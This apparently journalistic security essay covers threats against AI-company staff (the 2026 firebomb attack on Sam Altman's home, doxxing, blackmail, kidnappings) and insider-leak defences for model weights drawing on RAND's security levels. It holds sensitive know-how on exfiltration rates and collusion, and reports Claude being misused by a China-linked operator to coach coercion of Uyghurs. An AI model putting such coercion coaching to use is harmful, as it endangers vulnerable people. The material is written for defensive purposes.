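An employee may have only an hour to respond when someone threatens them or publishes their address, whereas they can take a week to check a suspicious job offer. A company has to decide beforehand who does what, because the first report of a threat is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

### What has happened so far

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside the office. According to WIRED, an internal message said a man from the protest group Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Police had received an emergency call that morning, and a scanner recording included a claim that he might have bought weapons. The company sent staff three pictures of him and told them to take off their badges when leaving. Later a senior security manager wrote that there was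 no sign of an active threat.

His own group, Stop AI, said in a public statement that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police. When members found his home unlocked and empty, they also alerted AI companies. The group knew of no specific threat, and WIRED's report mentions no arrest, but keeping staff indoors for an afternoon was still reasonable while nobody knew where he was.

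At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down, according to the federal complaint described in the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with trying to murder Altman and a guard at the house. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

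Published accounts of the complaint and a July hearing give no source for the list of AI executives' addresses he allegedly carried. The addresses could have come from people-search sites, property records, news coverage or another person, so the case is not evidence that deleting brokers' listings would have prevented the attack.

The Wall Street Journal found other threats in police records. That April, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for the theft of his work. Police recorded a terroristic threat but arrested nobody, and the man said he had no real desire to hurt anyone. In June the company reported the Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and had written that he would bring his pistol. A security team watching only for opponents of AI would have missed both the job applicant and the customer.

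### How far the sevenfold rise can be trusted

Liferaft, the monitoring company that reported the sevenfold rise in threats, belongs to Securitas, the world's second-largest security firm, according to the investigative reporter Boguslaw (2026).

The figure would be hard to interpret even if a neutral body had produced it. The Journal gives no starting number, and a rise from 20 threats to 140 is very different from a rise from 2,000 to 14,000. One angry person can also write 50 posts. Liferaft's July report drew on thousands of posts about anger at executives and opposition to data centres and their resource use, so if some of those counted as threats, part of the rise is ordinary protest. The count also covers April, when the attack on Altman's home presumably led more people to write about violence against AI executives.

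Police records are better evidence because each entry describes an event, but there are few entries, and staff may have reported a larger share of incidents after April. Threats probably became more common in spring 2026, by an unknown amount. A security lead will learn more from a monthly count of the company's own cases: how many different people made threats, how many named an employee, and how many turned up in person.

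### The first day

Suppose someone posts Nella Brandvold's home address and photograph on a forum at nine in the evening, and another user replies that somebody should go to her house. A colleague sees the posts and phones the company's duty line.

The duty officer starts by saving the whole page, with its web address, the account names, the replies and the time. This takes five minutes and must come before any removal request, because the post may vanish along with the proof of who wrote it. American police can ask a platform to keep an account's records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but they need to know which account to ask about. Nobody should reply to the thread or forward the address to colleagues. If a user writes that they are on their way, the officer calls the police first, then Nella, and then saves the page.

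The next step is to judge how imminent the danger is. Whether the person has named a time, obtained a weapon, travelled to the city or turned up before matters more than how vicious the language is. So does whether they have just lost a job or broken with friends. The Oklahoma man named a weapon and a place, but he lived more than a thousand miles away. The man Stop AI expelled had made no specific threat that the group knew of, but his case was more urgent because he was missing and had renounced nonviolence.

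The absence of explicit threats is not reassuring either. PauseAI, a separate campaign group, said that the man accused of the April attack had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

A company can set its threshold for calling the police too high. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided that the risk was not "credible and imminent" and banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report might have changed nothing, and the user had not threatened OpenAI's staff. But if a company reports only threats that are both credible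 and imminent, it won't tell the police about a credible threat with no date.

Two thresholds work better than one. Imminent danger justifies an emergency call, and a believable threat without a date justifies a report to the police within a day. Under the second threshold, police will visit some people who were only venting, and those visits will harm them.

Nella should get the news by phone from someone who can stay on the line and answer questions. Everyone who lives with her needs to know too, and she can decide whether to tell her children's school. If the published address is an old one, its current residents need a warning. In 2017 a gamer in Kansas gave an opponent an address where he no longer lived. A hoaxer phoned in a false report of a killing and hostages there, and a police officer shot dead a resident who had no part in the quarrel.

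The company should contact the police force where Nella lives, even if it has already called the one near the office, and ask dispatchers to note that the address may attract hoax emergency calls, known as swatting. A police report number also helps later, when a platform or a court asks for proof.

Pictures of the suspect help guards and receptionists identify him. OpenAI's decision to send them to staff is defensible because the alleged danger was to anyone near the building. But it also showed a large workforce the face of a man who had not been charged. When the threat concerns one engineer, only the guards and her household need the picture.

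Once the company has saved the evidence, it can ask the forum to remove the post and search engines to remove the page from their results. Private requests are better than a public complaint, which would lead more people to look for the post. Deletion laws work too slowly to help on the first night, but they can be used to remove the data broker listing that the poster may have used.

Nella then has to choose between staying and leaving. Leaving makes sense if someone who has her address has also shown intent to harm her, or if nobody knows where a person thought to be dangerous is. If she leaves, she should avoid her parents' home, because a stranger may be able to find that too. If she stays, she needs working locks, lights and a camera, and a neighbour who knows whom to call. She should also change her running route and times, and turn off location sharing on her phone.

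Each of these measures needs an end date, or Nella will stay in a hotel indefinitely or go home without anyone deciding that she should. A first review after three days and another after 30 is a sensible default. Reviewers should ask whether the person who made the threat has made contact again, where that person is, and whether the address has reappeared. If there has been an arrest, every court date should prompt another review, since a judge may release the accused.

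### Executives and engineers

The same steps apply to a chief executive and to an engineer, but their resources are very different.

| | Executive with protection | Engineer without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Often widely known, so guards and barriers matter most | Often still possible to hide, so a hotel or a move can work |
| Night-time alarm | Guards at the house | The company's duty line and the police |
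| Travel | Staff plan routes and check for protests | The engineer changes times and route, or the company pays for taxis |
| Public reply | Sometimes useful | Usually unwise, because it confirms who and where they are |
| Duration | Permanent team | Days or weeks, with a review date |

Hours after the attack on his home, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. It is impossible to know whether it worked. An engineer who did the same would show strangers what her family looks like and gain little, because few of the people threatening her would have seen her as a public figure.

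Company spending on protection favours executives. In 2025, 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection, up from 26.8% in 2021, according to figures in the Journal. Palantir's spending rose to nearly $3 million. Companies disclose this spending because it benefits their top executives, so the figures don't cover protection for ordinary staff, which can be cheap. If ten engineers a year each need two weeks in a hotel at $300 a night, the total is $42,000. The duty officer should be able to approve such a stay at three in the morning without having to reach a manager.

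The office is often an engineer's main protection, but the company may not always be able to provide it. When guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites authorised a strike over pay around the start of September 2026, Anthropic told employees it was best to work from home, Boguslaw reports. That advice would be wrong for someone whose address a stranger has just published, so the company needs another place to send them.

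### Blackmail

Blackmail differs from other threats because the blackmailer needs the victim to keep quiet. The usual response of warning colleagues and calling in a team can cause the exposure the victim fears. Suppose a stranger discovers that an engineer has gambling debts and demands a list of the people on his team. The engineer may fear that his wife, friends or employer will find out about the debts, and he may fear his employer finding out most if he expects to lose his job over them.

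If the company has a confidential channel that does not punish disclosure, the engineer can report his secret and keep his job, and a threat to inform his employer no longer works. The blackmailer can still threaten to tell the engineer's wife, so the channel only weakens the blackmail. It helps most if the engineer uses it before he meets any demand, because handing over the list would give the blackmailer a second secret to use against him.

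For similar reasons, American security clearance rules count it in a person's favour if they have taken steps to make themselves less vulnerable to exploitation. Good trials of such channels are hard to find, so the case for them rests mainly on this reasoning and on government practice.

Paying is a poor alternative. In 2020 a blackmailer who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, e-mailed patients and demanded about €200 each to keep their therapy notes private. Many of the records had already appeared online by then, and patients who paid had no way to make him delete his copy. An engineer blackmailed over a personal secret faces the same problem. If the demand is for documents, giving in is worse, because he can't take them back and the blackmailer still knows the secret.

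Someone outside the employee's management chain, such as a lawyer or counsellor under contract, should run the confidential channel for reporting coercion. They need to explain any exceptions to confidentiality at the start. The hardest case is an engineer who can reach the model weights and is under pressure to use that access. The company has to pause the access, but it doesn't need to know about the debts or other problems being used as leverage. The person running the channel can request a pause without giving a reason. If the company also pauses access for holidays and travel, colleagues are less likely to suspect a problem. The engineer must keep full pay and return to the same job, or people are unlikely to use the channel.

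The channel should also accept reports from people threatened with a "secret" that is false. A fake picture can frighten an employee as much as a real one, and the employee may doubt that anybody will believe them.

### Pressure through relatives abroad

A fellow student threatened the student in Boston through Chinese security services, and a newer case shows this kind of pressure on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, according to RedState's *Iran, China and a Yemeni Missile Cell All Tried to Weaponize Claude* (2026), a China-linked operation searched more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels for Uyghurs in Syria whom it could pressure or pay to inform on armed groups. Claude translated the replies for the operator, who spoke no Arabic,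 and coached him in exploiting money troubles, separation from family and relatives still living in Xinjiang.

The same method could be used against AI developers' staff. It needs only a list of people, some knowledge of their families and a model that writes their language, so the operator no longer has to speak it. But an engineer in California has police protection and a lawful job, unlike many exiles in Syria, and RedState's summary does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

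If someone threatens an employee's relatives in another country, the company cannot protect them, but it can pay for an independent lawyer, help with visas or moving costs, and put the employee in touch with the FBI or its local equivalent. The employee should decide whether and when to contact the authorities, because an official inquiry could make matters worse for the relatives. However, the company has to report any demand for model weights or other critical secrets, and staff should know that before they ask for help. It also helps if the employee can truthfully tell the person making the demand that nobody can get the material alone.

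### What kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders suggest

The closest documented cases of violent coercion come from cryptocurrency. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and his partner. They cut off one of the co-founder's fingers before police freed the couple. That May, another gang in Paris abducted the father of a man who had made money in cryptocurrency and cut off one of the father's fingers before police freed him.

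Cryptocurrency attracts kidnappers because one frightened person can transfer a fortune in minutes and nobody can reverse it. An engineer's company shares are much less attractive because they are difficult to sell before the company goes public, and afterwards a broker can delay or freeze a suspicious transfer. The staff most similar to cryptocurrency holders are engineers who can copy the model weights alone, much as a holder with a single key can move funds alone. Staff who hold a lot of cryptocurrency and talk about it online face a similar risk.

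The attack on the father is the most relevant case for AI developers' staff. The kidnappers targeted a relative, who probably had less protection than the wealthy man himself. Employees who post about their wealth may therefore be putting their parents at risk. The company should also tell staff in writing that anyone held by force should hand over whatever the kidnappers want, including passwords, and that it will never discipline them for doing so.

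### When monitoring becomes surveillance of critics

To spot threats, security teams read public posts and keep files on people who worry them. This monitoring can easily extend to people who merely dislike the company. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. His evidence came largely from a podcast with Anthropic's security managers and from a job advertisement.

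In the podcast, one manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had given an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest. The team sent a visiting executive to the hotel by another route. Another manager wanted to move towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". The advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

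Anthropic rejected the article's headline and framing, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*. The company denied that it was building a predictive system to monitor activists, or had ever said so, and described the work as ordinary physical security for staff. It did not dispute the advertisement's wording, but said activism was one of many categories of risk a security team watches.

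The published evidence supports a view between the two accounts. "Pre-crime", the phrase that drew attention to the story, is Boguslaw's, not the company's. Avoiding a protest requires only its time and place, which organisers want people to know. But an analyst hired under that advertisement could reasonably think the job includes profiling peaceful campaigners. Anthropic could remove the doubt by replacing "activism" with "violence, stalking and trespass".

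Anthropic told the Journal that it had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. This suggests that tracking can work, but the company did not say how many people it was tracking in total. Five matches from a list of 20 people would be much stronger evidence of foresight than five from a list of 5,000.

One police report shows how hard such judgements are. A user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to San Francisco police five days later, according to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*. The company told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them the chats, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation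 Shows*. Police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could face liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also expected that growing hostility would push AI companies to report people they shouldn't.

Reporting the man was right, given what happened at Tumbler Ridge, but withholding the messages is harder to defend. Users have good reason to want their conversations kept from the police. Once a company has named someone as a would-be killer, though, the exact words are the fairest evidence, whether they help or hurt him. American law lets a provider volunteer messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and if this was one, five days was too long to wait. Otherwise, police can seek a warrant.

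Workable limits would let a security team do its job without keeping watch on opponents:

- The team opens a file on a person only for conduct such as a threat, stalking, a break-in or an attempt to get a weapon. Opinions, membership of a group and attendance at a protest are not enough.
- For protests, it records the time, place and expected size, and does not identify the people who attend.
- It does not use false accounts to join campaign groups, or try to unmask anonymous critics.
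- A second person approves each file, which expires after 90 days unless there is new conduct.
- When it reports someone to the police, it preserves the exact messages and hands them over as soon as the law allows.
- Lobbyists, press officers and managers cannot see the files.
- The company publishes how many people it tracked and reported each year.

Contracts with outside firms should include the same limits. RANE Network, a corporate intelligence company, offered a US energy regulator a report on rising "anti-technology sector sentiment", according to Boguslaw's August article. A company that buys such reports can end up with a file on its critics that its own rules would forbid.

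These limits would miss some dangerous people. Going by PauseAI's account of his messages, the man accused of attacking Altman's home would probably not have met the test for opening a file. But a team that opened files on everyone who wrote similar things would have had thousands of files and no good way to pick him out. Campaigners may notice more than any monitoring service because they know one another. In November 2025, Stop AI reported one of its own members to the police and warned the companies it was protesting against. Groups will be less willing to do the same if they believe those companies are spying on them.

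## How to limit what one targeted employee can give away

Some recruiters, blackmailers and fake login pages will succeed however well a company prepares its staff. The damage then depends on what the targeted employee can access, and a company has far more control over that than over the attackers.

### What a company can lose

The theft of model weights is the most complete loss. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The weights may reveal the architecture. The thief also avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words for a model like GPT-4.

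Unpublished methods are harder to protect than model weights because they can be so small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's work to training techniques and other know-how. Specialists at the study's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be worth as much as a large purchase of chips. Unlike stolen weights, which work immediately, a stolen method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, but that person can apply it to every later model.

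Three other losses look smaller but help an adversary reach the weights and methods.

| What the company loses | How one person can give it away | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying very large files | Few people able to copy, two approvals, caps on outgoing data |
| Unpublished methods | A conversation, a few lines of code, a photographed screen | Separate projects |
| Credentials | A fake login page or a borrowed laptop | Narrow permissions that expire |
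| Plans | A shared calendar or a recorded meeting | Smaller meetings, searches for hidden devices |
| Knowledge of colleagues | Naming who is in debt, unhappy or about to leave | Very little, since people who work together get to know each other |

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels, each defined by the kind of attack it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of one operation |
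|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with far less money but inside access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The strongest states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

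Level 3 is the first to cover insider threats, so a company can fully meet level 2 and still have little protection against an engineer whom an outsider has recruited.

The levels are based on interviews with about 30 security and AI specialists, not on tests of real companies. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set a standard for that level in AI data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have added five parallel levels for protecting methods.

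Most accounts of what developers do come from the press. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described fingerprint locks, offline systems for some technology and limits on who could discuss a project in shared offices. In November 2026 Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI also walls off parts of its offices, and that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter. An outsider can't tell from these accounts which level either company meets.

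### Why the number of people matters

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that someone recruits, coerces or deceives them, or steals their login. With 200 people, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With 20 people it is 18%. Nobody knows the true rate, so these figures only show how the risk changes with the number of people who have access.

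If two people must act together, an adversary needs at least two of the 20 in the same year, and the chance of that is 1.7%.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

The three smaller groups match the limits RAND proposes for level 3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights but may take out only a little data, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them.

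Two-person approval does little when a large group has access. Cutting access from 200 people to 20 lowers the risk more than making the 200 work in pairs, and doing both works much better than either alone.

This assumes that each person's risk stays the same when the group shrinks, but an adversary can study 20 people more closely than 200. If that raised each person's risk from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one compromise would be back at 88%. A company that cuts access therefore has even more reason to keep job titles and contribution notes vague, so that outsiders cannot work out who still has access.

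The 1.7% also assumes that compromises are independent. A recruiter who has won over one engineer can ask which teammates are short of money, then be introduced to them by a friend they trust. If the recruiter had a one in four chance of gaining a second person whenever exactly one of the 20 was compromised, the chance of two would rise from 1.7% to about 6%.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* alleges that two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about the company's users. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, and the charges against the other remain allegations. If those charges are true, a rule letting any two authorised employees open an account together might not have stopped the pair.

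If the system chooses the second approver at random, two colluding employees are less able to approve each other's requests. If two of the 20 are colluding, a request from one has only a 1 in 19 chance of reaching the other. The security team should see every refused request, or the first conspirator can keep trying until the other is chosen.

### Two cases from inside AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*), he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. Meanwhile he was discussing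 a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founding another.

Ding took about six pages a day on average, which an alarm for large transfers would probably miss. A block on uploads to personal accounts would have had a better chance of stopping him. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that anyone found him through public information. He had his own business plans, and he applied for a Chinese government talent programme himself.

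The second case has not reached a verdict. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and in October prosecutors charged one of its engineers with trying to intercept conversations. The complaint alleges that he planned to place more devices and had asked about meeting rooms and calendars, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

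Attorney General Todd Blanche linked the case to national security, but the engineer is not charged with spying. According to Mint, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he is charged only under a recording law and that prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings, and there is no sign that anyone targeted him through public information.

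OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Limiting access to the weights would not have stopped the alleged plan, because a microphone picks up what people say about methods and strategy. The room had no security camera when the device was placed there. RAND recommends that companies search thoroughly for unauthorised devices about once a month where they keep their weights, and the same routine would suit rooms where executives meet.

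Companies can't count on the authorities to notice a compromised employee first. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

### Restricting access to the weights

Most staff need to use a model, but few need to copy it. At level 3, RAND would have everyone work through software that makes copying difficult. In one version, a researcher can run any code on the server that holds the weights but can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because a compressed or partial copy may still work. One person could remove that much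 in about eight years, and fifty people using their full allowances could do it in two months, so RAND would also cap the number of accounts.

Restricting access to model weights slows research, including safety research. Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, need full access to the weights. A company that follows RAND's advice has to rebuild those tools or move the work to isolated rooms. Some specialists RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

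Access should also expire. If Nella Brandvold needs the weights of a speech model for a two-week experiment, her permission should end after two weeks unless she renews it. Otherwise each project leaves a few more people with access they no longer use, and the group of 20 grows back towards 200.

Two-person approval takes time and attention. If a team makes 40 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check, approvals take nearly seven hours a day. Hurried approvers stop reading the requests, and then one compromised person can again act alone. The rule works best for rare and serious actions. For a full copy of the weights, RAND recommends several approvers, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Keeping two people on call for emergencies is safer than adding an override, which an insider could also use.

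### Separating projects

Methods cannot be kept only on one guarded server, because the people who use them remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the main defence, which means dividing knowledge so that no one has all of it. At their level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds a written list of members for each project and separate confidentiality agreements. By level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects.

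Separating information among employees limits what a friendly stranger can learn from one of them at a conference, since an engineer cannot reveal a method she has never seen. It also limits what an impostor can learn by getting hired. Anthropic warned in its stock market listing filing that people seeking jobs "under false identities" had targeted the company and would keep doing so, according to Constantin.

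Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict separation prevents some of this. Separated teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments. At levels 4 and 5, the restrictions extend to private life, with rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships and even living quarters on site. The specialists mostly agreed that these measures improve security and have drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

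AI assistants can undo the separation between teams. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code, it may suggest one team's unpublished method to an engineer on another team. The simplest fix is to let the assistant read only what the person using it is allowed to read, though its suggestions will be less useful.

Separation can also keep staff from learning about something dangerous or dishonest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected whistleblower channels from level 2 up. Whoever receives those reports needs permission to hear about every project, or an engineer could break the rules just by raising a concern.

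### Watching for copying

Model weights are so large that unauthorised copying is fairly easy to notice. RAND's level 3 combines automatic alarms for unusual traffic with people who check samples of what goes in and out. Documents and code are much smaller, so the destination of a transfer is a better warning sign than its volume. Software can block uploads to private accounts and copying to unapproved memory sticks without anyone reading an employee's messages.

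Some companies monitor people as well as files. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Monitoring staff will flag some innocent people, and it can discourage employees from making the early reports that a company depends on.

A company can make monitoring less of a burden on staff by telling them exactly what it records and by starting with the systems that hold weights and unpublished methods. The rules should apply to executives too, since they usually know the most about the company's plans.

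### When someone leaves

When someone leaves, their access to shared documents, chat groups, cloud accounts and everything else should end within the hour. This is the cheapest of the measures. People who change teams should also lose their old team's access, because permissions tend to accumulate with each move. Ending access when he left would not have recovered Ding's files, because he had moved them to his personal account months before he resigned.

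It also doesn't remove what a person remembers. The specialists rated former employees as a risk that even the least capable adversaries could exploit, and AI staff change jobs often. Many leavers don't know which parts of their knowledge are secret, so an exit interview should name the methods they may not discuss. A short list is easier to remember and obey, so it can leave out methods that a competitor would find independently within a few weeks.
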